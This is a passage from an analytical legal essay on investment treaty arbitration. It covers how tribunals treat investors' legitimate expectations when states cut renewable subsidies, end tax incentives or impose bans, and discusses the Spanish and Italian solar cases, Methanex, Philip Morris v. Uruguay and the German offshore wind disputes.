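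So an investor can win even if the tribunal finds that the law was not a promise. Biggs examined 35 awards from the Spanish, Italian and Czech disputes up to September 2020 and found that most tribunals took the narrower view of investors' expectations. Yet tribunals have found a breach in the vast majority of the Spanish cases, as Yu (2024) notes in *Disentangling Legal Stability from Legitimate Expectations*. Many of those tribunals faulted how Spain made the change rather than the change itself.

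### Written confirmations to individual plants

Some investors had individual confirmation from the government in addition to the decree. Masdar, an energy company from Abu Dhabi, invested through a Dutch subsidiary in three solar thermal plants. In December 2010 the Spanish government sent each plant's operating company a written decision confirming that the plant qualified for payment under Royal Decree 661/2007 for its "operational lifetime".

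The tribunal in *Masdar v. Spain* (2018) noted that other tribunals disagreed about whether a general law could create an expectation. It found that it did not need to take sides, because the company that ran the plant had received a decision addressed to it, and the tribunal could hardly imagine a more specific commitment. Masdar won €64.5 million. PV Tech's *Spain ordered to pay €290m-plus over subsidy u-turn* mentions this award and a larger one to the American company NextEra, which also complained that Spain had gone back on written assurances.

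The confirmations are strong evidence of what Spain had undertaken, but they do not fit the usual test well. Masdar had committed itself to the plants well before December 2010, so it cannot have relied on the confirmations when it first decided to invest. The confirmations also stated that the plants came under the decree, which leaves open what the decree guaranteed. But the words "operational lifetime" probably added something, because they are hard to reconcile with Spain being able to remove the plants from the scheme three years later.

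### What each reading is worth

To illustrate the difference, suppose a plant cost €100 million and its owner expected to earn 12% a year on it, or €12 million. The state then changes the scheme, and the plant earns 7%, or €7 million, with twenty years remaining. For simplicity, these are profits after running costs and after setting money aside to recover the original outlay, and there is no tax.

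The owner loses €5 million a year, or €100 million in total. But money that would have arrived in 2040 is worth less than money today, so tribunals usually discount future losses. The tribunal in the Antin case, for example, measured the fall in the investment's market value by the present value of the lost cash flows, as Chambers reports. At a discount rate of 8%, the calculation is:

€5 million × (1 − 1.08⁻²⁰) ÷ 0.08 ≈ €49 million

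| Reading of the law | What the state owes |
|---|---|
| It promised nothing specific (*Charanne*) | Nothing, unless the cut was unreasonable or disproportionate |
| It promised that the basic scheme would not be overturned (*Eiser*) | About €49 million if the state replaced the scheme, nothing if it only adjusted it |
| It promised a reasonable return (*RREEF*) | Nothing if 7% is reasonable, about €10 million if the reasonable figure is 8% |
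| A written confirmation promised this plant the old tariff (*Masdar*) | About €49 million |

Under the *Eiser* reading, compensation is close to all or nothing. A state that trims the tariff pays nothing, but one that cuts too far owes the investor's full loss, measured against the old scheme. Under the *RREEF* reading, compensation rises gradually as the investor's return falls, but the amount depends heavily on which return the tribunal considers reasonable. Here, a difference of one percentage point in that return changes the amount by almost €10 million.

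Debt explains part of the disagreement about how severe the Spanish cuts were. Suppose the owner borrowed €70 million of the plant's cost at 6% interest and put in €30 million of its own money. Interest takes €4.2 million a year, so the cuts reduce the owner's share of the profit from €7.8 million to €2.8 million, a drop of almost two thirds, and loan repayments may consume the rest. A government looking at the whole plant sees a respectable 7% return, even though the owner may be close to losing its entire investment, as Eiser was.

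The example also leaves out past income. If the plant had already earned 12% for five years, a state that treats 7% as the proper return might count the extra €25 million against future payments. The *RREEF* and *RWE* tribunals both objected to counting past earnings like this, so the owner could have a claim even if 7% is a fair return for the future.

Actual awards vary just as widely, even among investors challenging the same Spanish reforms. According to UNCTAD's list, Mitsui, a Japanese company, claimed €199 million and won €31.5 million, or 16%. The investors in *DCM Energy* won 43% of their claim, and those in *Cordoba Beheer* won €6.8 million of the €6.9 million they asked for. Some of this variation reflects how ambitious the claims were.

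### Italy: contracts that did not settle the matter

Italian solar producers appeared to be in a stronger position. From 2005 Italy ran a series of incentive programs that offered fixed tariffs for 20 years. Each qualifying producer received a letter from GSE, the state-owned company that paid the tariffs. In one letter that Biggs quotes, GSE admitted a named plant to a tariff of €0.346 per kilowatt-hour and described the tariff as constant for all 20 years. The producer then signed a contract with GSE that repeated the rate and gave the start and end dates for payment.

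In 2014, with consumers bearing the rising cost, Italy passed a decree nicknamed *Spalmaincentivi*, or "incentive spreader". Owners of larger plants could choose between lower tariffs over 24 years, lower tariffs now and higher ones later, or a straight cut for the rest of the 20 years. The straight cut was between 6% and 8%, depending on the plant's size. At 8%, the tariff in the letter would have fallen to about €0.318. Italy also introduced an annual administration fee.

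Tribunals usually give contracts the most weight, so these claims should have been easier than the Spanish ones. The investors in *Greentech v. Italy* (2018) won. The majority thought that the decrees, letters and contracts together repeatedly and precisely assured particular investors that the tariff would not change for two decades. It also found a breach of the treaty's umbrella clause, which requires a state to keep the obligations it has entered into with investors. The tribunal in *CEF Energia v. Italy* (2019) also found a breach of FET. The awards were modest, at €11.9 million and €9.6 million respectively.

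Seven months after *CEF*, the tribunal in *Belenergia v. Italy* (2019) dismissed a similar claim. It saw the GSE contracts as standard forms that implemented the incentive decrees, so they changed when the law did. Belenergia had also bought its plants when Italy was already reducing support for new ones. The investors in *SunReserve v. Italy* (2020) lost too. That tribunal noted that the 2003 Italian decree on which the programs rested called for fair remuneration of the costs of building and running a plant. Investors could expect fair remuneration but not a constant tariff, and a cut of a few percent still left them fairly remunerated. The *RREEF* tribunal had read the Spanish law similarly.

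The decisions differ on what the contract added to the decree. On the *Belenergia* view, GSE merely recorded what the decree provided on the day of signing, so the producer had no more than a general law. This view has some merit, since GSE negotiated nothing and the contracts contained no stabilization clause. But Italy chose to send each producer a letter and sign a contract with start and end dates, and it is difficult to see why it did so except to make the tariff look secure to investors and their banks. The main purpose of such a contract is to guarantee a fixed price for a fixed term. *Greentech* therefore seems the better decision on breach, while the small size of the cut is a good reason for the small award.

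### Romania: a tax break with an end date

*Micula v. Romania* (2013) concerned tax incentives. To draw investment into poor regions, Romania passed an ordinance in 1998 that exempted companies there from customs duties on raw materials and from some other taxes. In 1999 the government made the Ștei-Nucet region, in the northwest, eligible for ten years. Ioan and Viorel Micula, brothers with Swedish citizenship, built food and drink factories there. Each of their companies obtained a certificate, valid until April 2009, confirming that it qualified.

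Romania was also negotiating to join the EU, and the European Commission regarded the incentives as unlawful state aid. Romania ended nearly all of them in February 2005, four years early.

A majority of the tribunal found a breach of FET. It inferred a promise to keep the incentives unchanged from the ordinance's purpose and terms, the certificates and Romania's conduct, although no single document contained that promise. All of these suggested that a company that invested in the region would keep its benefits for the full ten years. The third arbitrator, Georges Abi-Saab, dissented. He saw the ordinance as an ordinary general incentive law and thought the certificates only recorded who qualified for it.

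The majority accepted that Romania had ended the incentives for a legitimate aim, EU membership. Romania still lost, because it had led the investors to rely on a ten-year term and had not told them in good time that the incentives would end early. It had also continued to hold them to their obligation under the ordinance to maintain their investments for twice as long as they enjoyed the benefits. The tribunal awarded 376 million lei (about €84 million at the time) plus interest. Roughly two thirds of the amount before interest was for lost profits on sales of finished goods.

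The Romanian incentives in *Micula* had a clear end date, whereas Spain argued for years in its cases about what its decree had guaranteed. The end date made the loss easier to calculate, because the tribunal could ask what the companies would have earned had the incentives run to April 2009.

A tax claim may also fail because the treaty does not cover it. The Energy Charter Treaty excludes most tax measures, so RWE's tribunal could not consider Spain's 7% tax. The Miculas relied on a treaty between Sweden and Romania, which allowed the tribunal to hear their complaint about lost tax benefits.

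### Can a law for everyone be a promise to anyone?

States object to all these claims on the ground that legislatures can change their statutes, as the *Continental* tribunal noted. If a subsidy law binds the state for 25 years, it is unclear why a tax rate or a building code does not. A government that had miscalculated, as Spain's had, could then correct the mistake only by compensating the people who had profited from it.

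Yu makes a related argument about energy policy. The cost of solar and wind power has fallen sharply, so a subsidy that was necessary in one year may be excessive a few years later. Governments also have to weigh the interests of producers against those of consumers and the needs of the grid. Yu doubts that three arbitrators are equipped to second-guess those choices, and would entirely separate the duty to keep the law reasonably stable from investors' expectations. Tribunals would then ask only whether a change in the law was reasonable and proportionate, and would give the state considerable latitude.

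The argument for treating an incentive law as a promise is that, unlike a building code, it is meant to get people to make expensive investments they would not otherwise make. A solar plant earns back its cost over many years and its owner cannot move it, so the state gets the generating capacity at the start and pays for it later. Biggs compares this with estoppel, the doctrine that Bolivia invoked against Chile. He thinks a state should be liable for breaking a clear commitment, in a statute or anywhere else, if it made the commitment to attract investment and an investor reasonably relied on it. The tribunal in *9REN v. Spain* (2019) reasoned similarly. It required a clear and specific commitment, but saw no reason why a state could not make one in a regulation intended to induce investment.

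This seems a good answer to the objection in its absolute form. Royal Decree 661/2007 was general when Spain published it, but by 2013 it covered an identifiable group of registered plants whose owners had already spent their money. In Article 44(3), the government had specifically addressed what would happen to those plants if the tariffs changed. In its 2008 decree, Spain expressly reserved the right to change payments, so the government evidently knew how to warn investors, although it had reassured them in 2007.

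But the reply does not show that Spain promised the full tariff for 25 years. Article 44(3) protected existing plants from "revisions" under that article, which does not obviously cover a repeal of the entire decree. Spain repealed it by decree-law, which ranks above a royal decree, and a minister's decree cannot normally bind the legislature. An investor who had a lawyer check the 1997 law would have found only the reasonable return.

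The *RREEF* reading is probably the best of the three where an investor has nothing but the decree, because it gives the investor something for having relied on the state's invitation and still lets the state correct a subsidy that has become too generous. Its weakness is the benchmark. The *RWE* tribunal used a cap of 7.398%, a figure the Spanish government had chosen in 2014, after the dispute began. A state should not be able to set the limit of its own liability. A tribunal could avoid this by asking what return a careful investor would have considered reasonable when it built the plant, given interest rates and risks at the time.

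Much therefore depends on how the state drafted the incentive. The Miculas won because their incentive had an end date and each company had a certificate. The owner of a Spanish plant built under the 2008 decree also had a stated term, but had been warned that the payments might change. An open-ended tax exemption, whether for a factory or a data center, gives an investor a much weaker basis for a claim, because a legislature that never said how long the exemption would last breaks no promise by ending it.

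## General regulatory change: what an investor should have foreseen

An investor without a contract, a certificate or a stated term can rely only on the general law as it stood at the time of the investment. Unless the state has made a specific commitment, the investor must expect that law to change, sometimes at the investor's expense, and a tribunal will find a breach of FET only if the change was unfair for some other reason.

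### From *Saluka* to *El Paso*

The tribunal in *Saluka v. Czech Republic* weighed the investor's reasonable expectations against the state's legitimate interest in regulating. Saluka, a Dutch company in the Japanese Nomura group, owned a large share of IPB, one of four big Czech banks burdened with bad loans. The government gave financial help to the other three but not to IPB, which collapsed in 2000. The tribunal accepted that no investor can expect conditions to stay exactly as they were when it invested. It warned that taking some earlier statements about stability too literally would impose "inappropriate and unrealistic" obligations on states. Saluka still won under FET, because it could expect the government to treat similar banks even-handedly and the government had no good reason for leaving IPB out.

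The tribunal in *Parkerings v. Lithuania* (2007) was blunter, holding that a state has an "undeniable right" to pass, amend or cancel laws unless it has agreed otherwise, for example in a stabilization clause. A Norwegian company's Lithuanian subsidiary belonged to a consortium that had won a contract to run public parking in Vilnius, according to UNCTAD's *Parkerings v. Lithuania*. Changes in national law undercut the arrangement, and the city later ended the contract. When the company invested, Lithuania was a former Soviet republic preparing to join the EU, so new laws were likely. The company lost, having taken a known business risk without negotiating any protection against it.

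In *El Paso v. Argentina* (2011), the tribunal followed both awards but found a limit to the rule. El Paso, an American energy company, held stakes in Argentine oil and electricity businesses. Argentina had opened its electricity market in the 1990s and promoted it at road shows in the United States, Europe and Southeast Asia. Generators received "capacity payments", which helped cover the cost of building plants. Argentina had set these payments in dollars, but in the crisis it converted them to pesos, which by El Paso's account cut their value to 40%. It also converted price caps and private contracts to pesos at a one-to-one rate, and taxed oil exports.

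The tribunal found no specific commitment in the road shows, in a speech by President Carlos Menem or in a decree that promised "legal stability". It explained that a commitment can be specific if the state made it directly to the investor, even in a business meeting, or if its precise purpose was to guarantee stability. Investors in electricity had to expect reasonable amendments. Argentina said that its energy department had amended the market's procedures 131 times by late 2001.

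The tribunal held that the measures together breached FET because they amounted to a "total alteration" of the legal framework for foreign investment, even though no single measure was a breach. It compared this to creeping expropriation, in which a state takes property through a series of steps that would each be lawful alone.

The tribunal's reasoning is not entirely consistent. It found no special commitment, but then treated the scheme's various guarantees as a special commitment that the scheme would not be totally altered. It had also reasoned that an investor should expect the law to change drastically if circumstances change completely, and Argentina's circumstances had changed about as completely as a country's can in peacetime. The result makes more sense given the purpose of the dollar payments. Investors knew that Argentina had frequent crises, and the payments were meant to protect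 them from devaluation, but Argentina removed that protection when the devaluation came.

*El Paso* concerned the total alteration of a framework that Argentina had built to attract foreign capital. A ban is also a total alteration for any business that it closes, but most activities that states ban never had such a framework, so *El Paso* does not help every investor whose activity a state has halted. North Star, for example, had fished for crab where there were hardly any rules.

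### What a careful investor would have learned

Tribunals normally judge expectations as of the date of the investment. They ask what a careful investor would have known then about the law and where it was heading. The date is easy to fix for a single purchase of shares, but harder when an investor spends money over several years. Suppose a company buys land for a plant, the government then publishes a proposal to ban what the plant would do, and the company builds it anyway. The company has a much better claim for the land than for the plant.

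An investor that reorganizes its business after a regulatory change is announced can also lose its treaty claim. The tobacco company Philip Morris moved its Australian business under a Hong Kong affiliate in February 2011, about ten months after Australia announced plain packaging, and then brought a claim under the treaty between Hong Kong and Australia. The tribunal refused to hear the claim because the main purpose of the move was to gain treaty protection for a dispute that was already foreseeable. The tribunal ruled on abuse of the system rather than on FET, but its decision also depended on what the company knew and when.

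Diligence starts with the law in force and how often the state has changed it. It also covers bills before the legislature, official studies of the activity's risks and the state's commitments under other treaties. In *MTD v. Chile*, the tribunal halved the damages because the developer had failed to check the zoning. The same failure may defeat the claim of an investor to whom the state made no commitment, because an expectation that a simple inquiry would have corrected is not reasonable.

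An investor in a controversial industry can expect less. This seems fair up to a point, since the price of a business under political attack usually reflects the danger. But hindsight makes almost any regulation look foreseeable, and for nearly every industry a state could say that somebody had been calling for a ban. A useful test would be whether a competent adviser, at the time, would have named this kind of measure as a real possibility during the life of the project. Under *El Paso*, however, if the state has given protection against a foreseeable event, the investor's knowledge that the event might happen makes relying on that protection more reasonable.

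### A gasoline additive in California

*Methanex v. United States* is the usual example of an investor that entered a market knowing it was under scrutiny. Methanex, a Canadian company, made methanol, the main ingredient of the gasoline additive MTBE. Refiners added MTBE to make gasoline burn more cleanly, but it leaked from storage tanks into drinking water. In 1997 the California legislature commissioned a University of California study. In March 1999, after the study and public hearings, Governor Gray Davis ordered the removal of MTBE from the state's gasoline. Methanex initially claimed about $970 million, according to *Nafta Chapter Eleven Arbitral Tribunal* (2017).

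The tribunal in *Methanex v. US, Final Award* (2005) dismissed all the claims. It held that it had no jurisdiction, because the ban did not "relate to" a company that supplied only an ingredient of the banned product, and then explained why the claims would have failed anyway. It described an American market in which regulators at every level constantly monitored chemicals and commonly restricted them, under pressure from the press, companies, campaigners and voters. Environmental regulation had itself created the demand for MTBE. Methanex knew this and employed its own lobbyists, and nobody had made it any special promise to bring it into the market.

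States often quote the Methanex tribunal's statement that a non-discriminatory regulation for a public purpose, adopted with due process, is not an expropriation and requires no compensation unless the government had given the investor specific commitments that it would not regulate in this way. The tribunal was addressing expropriation there. It rejected Methanex's separate fair treatment claim, which alleged discrimination, mainly because NAFTA deals with discrimination in a different article.

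Later tribunals have nevertheless applied the reasoning to FET. The *El Paso* tribunal, for example, quoted the description of the American market when explaining that expectations depend on the circumstances. The point about known risks applies well enough to FET, since what an investor knew is the same fact under either clause, but the rule itself applies less well because a regulation can treat an investor unfairly without taking anything from it. In *Saluka*, the tribunal rejected the expropriation claim because it considered the measure legitimate regulation, then found a breach of FET in the same events.

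### Cigarette packets in Uruguay

The clearest application to FET came in *Philip Morris v. Uruguay* (2016). In 2008 Uruguay limited each cigarette brand to a single variety because it believed smokers took colors such as gold and blue to mean a less harmful cigarette. Philip Morris could keep selling Marlboro Red but had to withdraw the gold, blue and green versions. In 2009 Uruguay also required health warnings to cover 80% of the front and back of every packet, up from 50%. The company brought its claim under the treaty between Switzerland and Uruguay.

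The tribunal dealt first with expropriation and held that both measures were a valid use of Uruguay's police powers, meaning a state's power to regulate without owing compensation if it acts in good faith, for public purposes and without discrimination. The packaging rules only had to be aimed at a fall in smoking and "capable of contributing to its achievement" (quoted in IPKat, 2016), so the tribunal did not require proof that they had caused the fall.

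The police powers doctrine did not settle the FET claim, so the tribunal asked separately whether the measures were arbitrary and whether they had defeated a legitimate expectation. IISD's *Philip Morris v. Uruguay* reports that the tribunal found both measures reasonable and their effect on the business minor. Governments around the world had long regarded tobacco as harmful, so a tobacco company could expect only "progressively more stringent regulation". The tribunal added that a regulation is not open to objection just because it "breaks new ground" (Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, 2016). Philip Morris had to reimburse Uruguay $7 million.

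The second remark matters more for regulatory halts than the first. Philip Morris could hardly have predicted the single-variety rule, which had few if any precedents elsewhere, but the tribunal required only that the company foresee the general direction of regulation. An investor in an industry with a known hazard therefore gains little by arguing that the measure that hurt it was new.

Gary Born, the arbitrator Philip Morris appointed, agreed that the 80% warnings were lawful. In his *Concurring and Dissenting Opinion* (2016), he wrote that he shared almost all of the tribunal's conclusions and differed on two limited issues. One was a complaint about the Uruguayan courts, and the other was the single-variety rule, which he considered arbitrary because it was "wholly unnecessary" to its only stated aim, protecting consumers from deceptive trademarks.

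Born's objection has some force. Uruguay could have banned only misleading packets, but its rule also removed varieties that misled nobody. The majority held that tribunals should leave governments wide discretion in matters of public health. A simple rule is also easier to enforce than one that requires deciding case by case what each color suggests to smokers. Since the cost to the company was small, the majority was probably right to leave the choice to Uruguay. If the rule had closed the business, Born's question about whether it was needed would have been much harder to dismiss.

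### When a general law is still unfair

A general measure can breach FET even if the investor had no promise and should have foreseen the measure, because foreseeing that a state may regulate does not mean accepting that it may do so unfairly.

The clearest example is a retroactive law, which changes the legal effect of something already finished. A law that makes a fishing company hand back last year's earnings is retroactive, but a ban on fishing from next month is not, even if the company has just bought a boat. Some tribunals made this distinction in the Spanish cases when they objected to how Spain treated past earnings.

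The tribunal decided *Saluka* on the ground of discrimination. The investor has to identify a comparable business that the state treated better and show that there was no good reason for the difference. This is difficult when a ban applies to everyone, but easier when the ban has exemptions, especially if they cover domestic firms.

Investors also allege that a state's declared purpose was a pretext. Methanex argued that California had banned MTBE to give the market to producers of ethanol, a rival additive. It cited campaign contributions to Davis from Archer Daniels Midland, a large American ethanol producer, and a supposedly secret dinner that the company had held for him. The contributions were lawful, Methanex could not prove its suspicions about the dinner, and it admitted that its case depended on inference. The public record also contained evidence against pretext. The legislature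 had ordered the study before Davis became governor, the findings left him little choice, and California had asked the federal government to waive the rule that gasoline must contain such an additive, a waiver that would have hurt ethanol producers too. The tribunal ordered Methanex to pay the United States about $4.1 million in legal and arbitration costs.

In *Tecmed v. Mexico* the investor proved pretext because the agency's own record undercut the reasons it gave. This argument is much less likely to succeed against a state that gives its true reason from the start and can document it.

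The last ground is that the burden on the investor is out of proportion to the policy's aim. This ground causes the most disagreement because a tribunal cannot apply it without forming some view of the policy.

### Proportionality as a series of questions

Courts developed the proportionality test to review government measures that interfere with rights. Tribunals that use it ask some or all of the following questions in order, each illustrated here with Uruguay's single-variety rule.

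1. Does the measure pursue a legitimate public aim? Investors rarely win here unless they prove pretext. Protecting smokers from deception, and so reducing smoking, clearly qualified.

2. Is the measure suitable, in the sense that it can contribute to the aim? The Uruguay tribunal set this bar low when it asked only whether the rule was capable of helping.

3. Is it necessary, or would a milder measure have worked as well? Born's objection belongs here. A strict tribunal would look closely at the alternatives, while a deferential one would accept any reasonable choice.

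4. Does the investor bear an excessive burden compared with the public benefit? The loss of a few varieties of Marlboro was minor. Spain failed on this question in *RWE*, but only for some of the plants.

The order of the questions matters because a measure that cannot serve its aim fails even if it costs the investor little, while one that serves its aim well may still fail at the end. A state can often improve its position on the fourth question by giving notice, phasing in the rule, exempting projects that are nearly finished or helping businesses to convert. Each of these steps reduces the burden without weakening the eventual ban much.

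The investor has to prove the breach, including the facts behind any claim of discrimination or pretext, which Methanex failed to do. The state has to prove the conditions of any exception it invokes, such as the emergency clause that protected Argentina in *Continental*. Responsibility for proving proportionality is less clear. In principle the investor should identify the milder alternative and show that the measure's burden on it was excessive, but the government has the studies, drafts and minutes. Once an investor has shown a severe loss, a government that cannot produce any record of why it chose the measure is likely to have difficulty defending it, whatever the formal rule on proof.

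### How large a change must be

*Scholz v. Morocco* (2022) combines the default rule with a version of this test. After Scholz, a German company, invested in a steel business in Morocco, the government abolished a tax exemption and restricted exports. IISD's *Clarification of the legitimate expectations of investors* (2024) explains that the tribunal found no stabilization clause or specific commitment. The tribunal accepted that general rules can also create an expectation, but only if the state adopted them to attract investment in the sector and they determined the investor's decision to invest.

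Even then, a change in the rules breaches FET only if it is both disproportionate to its objective and unjustified by a legitimate public interest. The tribunal therefore measured the change against the reason for it, not against a fixed threshold such as a percentage of lost income. Morocco's changes were neither disproportionate nor unjustified, and Scholz lost on every claim.

Read literally, the double requirement could let a state with a genuine public purpose impose a grossly excessive burden on investors without liability, because the measure would be justified even though it was disproportionate. The tribunal may not have intended this, since it is difficult to call a grossly excessive measure justified. Tribunals in the Spanish cases used the similar words "unreasonable" and "disproportionate", and IISD leaves open whether the difference is more than terminology.

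Morocco's 2007 budget law had granted the tax exemption for five years, but the tribunal also held that a stated term in a general law is not a promise to keep the law for that term. The majority in *Micula* gave much more weight to Romania's ten-year term. The Miculas' certificates explain part of the difference, because Scholz had no document addressed to it. Still, the two awards are hard to reconcile on what a date in a statute means, and an investor cannot safely rely on a date alone.

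*Scholz* also raises the question of what the investor's expectations add to the claim. If a disproportionate and unjustified measure breaches FET regardless of those expectations, an investor without a commitment gains nothing by arguing that it expected better treatment. IISD makes this criticism, which supports Yu's proposal to assess changes in the law by their own reasonableness. Under that approach, what the investor could have foreseen would still matter, but mainly as evidence of how heavy a burden the change imposed.

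### When the science is unsettled

Governments often act before scientists agree. Tribunals have mostly examined how the government reached its decision and avoided deciding who was right about the science. In *Methanex*, the company's experts criticized the University of California's study. The tribunal thought that scientists could disagree with the study in good faith without it being a sham. It was impressed that the study was serious and had undergone public hearings and peer review. *Regulatory Expropriation and Legislative Change* (2026), a guide by the law firm WFW, quotes the tribunal's conclusion that California had "ordered a careful assessment of the problem" and responded reasonably to independent findings.

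The Uruguay award goes further. The tribunal accepted the single-variety rule because it was a plausible response to a well-established danger, although hardly anyone had tried such a rule and no study could have shown its effects in advance. A government can therefore act on an untested remedy, at least if the danger is serious and the cost to the investor is modest.

The hazard was established in both cases. MTBE was already in the water, and nobody doubted that smoking kills, so neither case tests the limits of precaution. It is harder to predict what a tribunal would do if the harm had not yet occurred and experts disagreed about whether it would. The awards on Colombian highland mining come closer to that situation.

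The reasoning so far suggests that a tribunal would ask whether the government had commissioned a competent assessment, considered the evidence against a halt, and planned to revisit the measure as knowledge improved. It would probably accept a smaller chance of harm if the possible harm was graver. But on the final question in the proportionality test, a government that is itself unsure whether the danger is real has a stronger case for a reversible pause than for a permanent closure.

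### The climate opinion of July 2025

In an advisory opinion of July 23, 2025, the International Court of Justice said that states have binding duties under international law to prevent and reduce the harm from climate change. They must act with due diligence, which means taking reasonable care and making serious efforts, but they keep wide discretion over the means. The opinion does not bind investment tribunals and created no new duties, but it makes it harder for an investor to describe climate regulation as an unexpected political choice.

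Lawyers have since drawn on the opinion to argue for a narrower reading of FET. Turmanauli and Louvet du Halgouët (2026), in *The Thin Line Between State Regulation and Investor Protection*, expect investors in carbon-intensive industries to struggle to claim that phase-outs were unforeseeable, and expect disputes to depend on how states carry out the phase-outs. They cite no award that has applied the opinion in this way, but they point to a declaration in which Judge Sarah Cleveland, who was on the Court, said that tribunals should not interpret investment treaties in isolation from states' climate duties.

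The date of investment still matters. Turmanauli and Louvet du Halgouët would allow much weaker expectations of stability to anyone who invested after July 2025. For earlier investments, they would look at the host state's own laws and policies, because several states disputed the existence or scope of these duties during the proceedings. That distinction is sensible, since a government that told the Court it had no such duty would find it awkward to then tell an investor that the duty had been obvious for years.

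Zhu (2025), in *Arbitrating Climate Transition*, proposes a more sweeping rule for coal. By the end of 2023, 84 countries had committed to phasing out coal or to building no new coal plants without carbon capture. Investors have challenged such policies in Canada, the Netherlands and Germany. Zhu argues that tribunals should not ask their usual question of whether the change was radical, because a phase-out has to be radical to work. Under Zhu's rule, a tribunal would first hold the state to any specific assurance it gave. If it gave none, the phase-out would stand unless it discriminated against foreign investors.

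This removes the difficulty that *El Paso* creates for bans, since a state can hardly phase out an industry without totally altering its rules. But it would also protect a state that allowed a company to finish a coal plant and ordered it to close a year later, so long as the state treated domestic owners just as badly. Investors ought to foresee that coal will be phased out, but not necessarily that this will happen without notice. A proportionality test would deal with that case better, and a tribunal could apply it without questioning the decision to give up coal.

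### Who should bear the cost

The argument for deference is partly about risk. Investors charge for the possibility that the law will change. Suppose a company would accept a return of 8% a year on a safe project, but believes that there is a 3% chance each year of a ban that would wipe out its investment. To do as well on average, it needs a return of *r* in the years without a ban, where:

0.97 × (1 + *r*) = 1.08, so *r* ≈ 11.3%

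On an investment of $100 million, that is about $3.3 million a year for bearing the risk. If the ban comes and the state also has to compensate the company, the company has been paid twice. Argentina made a similar point in *El Paso*, arguing that unstable economies offer higher profits as well as higher risks, and that investment treaties are not insurance against a crisis. The tribunal agreed that the treaties are not insurance of this kind.

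It may also be unfair to let foreign investors recover their losses from any harmful change in the law when domestic companies cannot, because taxpayers would then be insuring one group of owners for free. An investor that wants more protection can ask for a stabilization clause, and the state can then decide whether the project justifies granting one.

On the other side, the public benefits from cleaner water or safer products while a few owners bear a large part of the cost. Foreign owners have little political protection against this. The tribunal in *Tecmed* observed that they cannot vote in the host state, so legislators may find them easy to burden. A government that never has to compensate may also ban first and look for cheaper solutions later. A large mining company may be able to negotiate a stabilization clause, but a small operator has to accept the general law.

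Some of these points are weaker than they look. Although Methanex had no vote in California, it had lobbyists, as do most companies large enough to bring a treaty claim. Investors can also reduce the effect of any single ban by spreading their money across countries. The point about the state's incentives is stronger, because if governments changed the law carelessly, investors would demand higher returns everywhere, and consumers would pay for this through higher electricity bills and other prices.

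Where the state made no commitment, it therefore seems right for tribunals to defer to the state on whether to regulate, but to review more closely how it treats existing businesses. The company in the example knew that a ban might come and earned extra for taking the risk, so it has a weak claim to the next twenty years of profits, but a better one to some notice and a chance to finish work in progress, which a state can usually provide without much weakening its policy. If the state provides neither and gives no good reason, a tribunal can compensate the investor for the loss that a reasonable transition would have avoided, which will usually be far less than the value of the whole business.

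## Two halts judged more than once: German offshore wind and Colombian highland mining

On January 1, 2017, Germany cancelled most pending applications for wind farms in its part of the North Sea and the Baltic and began to award sites by tender. Two groups of developers brought claims under the Energy Charter Treaty. In December 2024 one tribunal ordered Germany to pay €241 million plus interest, and in May 2026 another found no breach. Three Canadian companies that had hoped to mine gold in the same Colombian highlands also received different rulings. Each set of awards concerns a single halt, so comparing them gives a rough test of how much the outcome depends on the investor's rights and how much on who decides the case.

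### From first come, first served to tenders

Most German offshore wind farms stand in the exclusive economic zone, the belt of sea beyond territorial waters where the state controls the use of the seabed and nobody can buy land. Under the old rules, a developer chose a site, surveyed it at its own expense and applied to the Federal Maritime and Hydrographic Agency. The agency gave priority to whoever was quickest and charged nothing for the site.

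No authority matched the wind farms to the cables that would carry their power. A developer could therefore hold a permit for a farm that had no way to sell electricity.

In 2012 Germany replaced the permit procedure with a fuller planning procedure, and the amendments delayed consent indefinitely for some developers. In March 2015 the agency announced that it would discontinue all procedures in zones 3 to 5, where it saw no prospect of a grid connection soon.

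The second step was the Offshore Wind Energy Act, in force from 2017. The state now chooses and surveys the sites, and developers bid for them. The winner gets a grid connection, payment for its electricity and the exclusive right to go through the planning procedure. The act exempted wind farms already running, and unfinished ones that had a confirmed grid connection and would start by the end of 2020. Some advanced projects in zones 1 and 2 could enter special tenders. Everyone else had to start again, and a survey or permit obtained under the old rules no longer counted.

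### What the Constitutional Court protected

Eighteen companies challenged the act in Germany's Federal Constitutional Court. Seventeen had only applied for approval, and one held a permit. None had started building or had a confirmed grid connection, but each had spent several million euros, mostly on studies of the seabed and marine life. Project companies of the Austrian construction group Strabag were among the seventeen applicants, according to STRABAG (2020).

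The Federal Constitutional Court's *Order of the First Senate of 30 June 2020* (2020) rejected most of the complaint. As in their 2016 ruling on the nuclear phase-out, the judges held that a permit is not property because it only confirms that a project meets the legal requirements. Developers regularly bought and sold these permits, but having a market price did not make them property. The constitutional freedom to pursue an occupation did not help the developers, because it can require transitional rules for a business already operating but does not protect money spent on a future one.

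That left the general protection of legitimate expectations, which in German law depends largely on whether a statute is retroactive. A statute with real retroactive effect changes the consequences of something already finished, and is nearly always unconstitutional. The wind act was what the court calls quasi-retroactive, because it changed what would happen to procedures that had begun but not ended, and so destroyed the value of the steps the developers had completed. A legislature may normally do this, but the retroactive effect itself has to be proportionate, even if the reform as a whole is a good idea.

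The court found points in favor of both sides. The first-come rule had encouraged developers to invest quickly, and long dealings with the agency could give the impression that everyone was working toward a finished wind farm. The companies had done their surveys between 2009 and 2011, and the ministry did not circulate a draft of the new act until April 2016. On the other hand, a system with no site planning was obviously temporary, permits expired if construction was late, and the companies had no prospect of a grid connection. They had also spent little compared with the more than €1 billion that a wind farm cost.

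The public interest therefore prevailed, with one exception. Some of the companies' old surveys were still useful to the state, which now had to survey the same sites itself. Reimbursing the companies for those surveys would not have slowed the reform or added to its cost, so denying them the money was unnecessary. The court gave the legislature a year to arrange compensation and ordered the government to refund one fifth of the companies' legal expenses.

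The court required compensation only for necessary work that the state could still use, on sites awarded by the end of 2030. It largely excluded the marine surveys because they also went out of date after five years under the old rules. Mainstream, the Irish-led group that later lost its treaty claim, applied for reimbursement under the new provision. An AI-generated case summary, *Mainstream Renewable Power Ltd and others v. Federal Republic of Germany*, reports that the authorities recognized €398,000 of the €2.4 million Mainstream submitted.

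This solution is easy to defend, since the state should not take useful data for free. But it ties compensation for the developers' reliance to what the state can use. Two companies may have trusted the same rules and spent the same amount, but only a company whose site the state later puts out to tender gets anything back.

### *Strabag v. Germany*

Strabag and two German subsidiaries, each 51% owned by Strabag, had meanwhile started an arbitration in 2019. On December 18, 2024, the tribunal found that the changes had breached the investors' legitimate expectations and amounted to a creeping expropriation of their projects, according to IISD's *First ICSID award against Germany*. As in *El Paso*, the tribunal looked at the cumulative effect of a series of measures.

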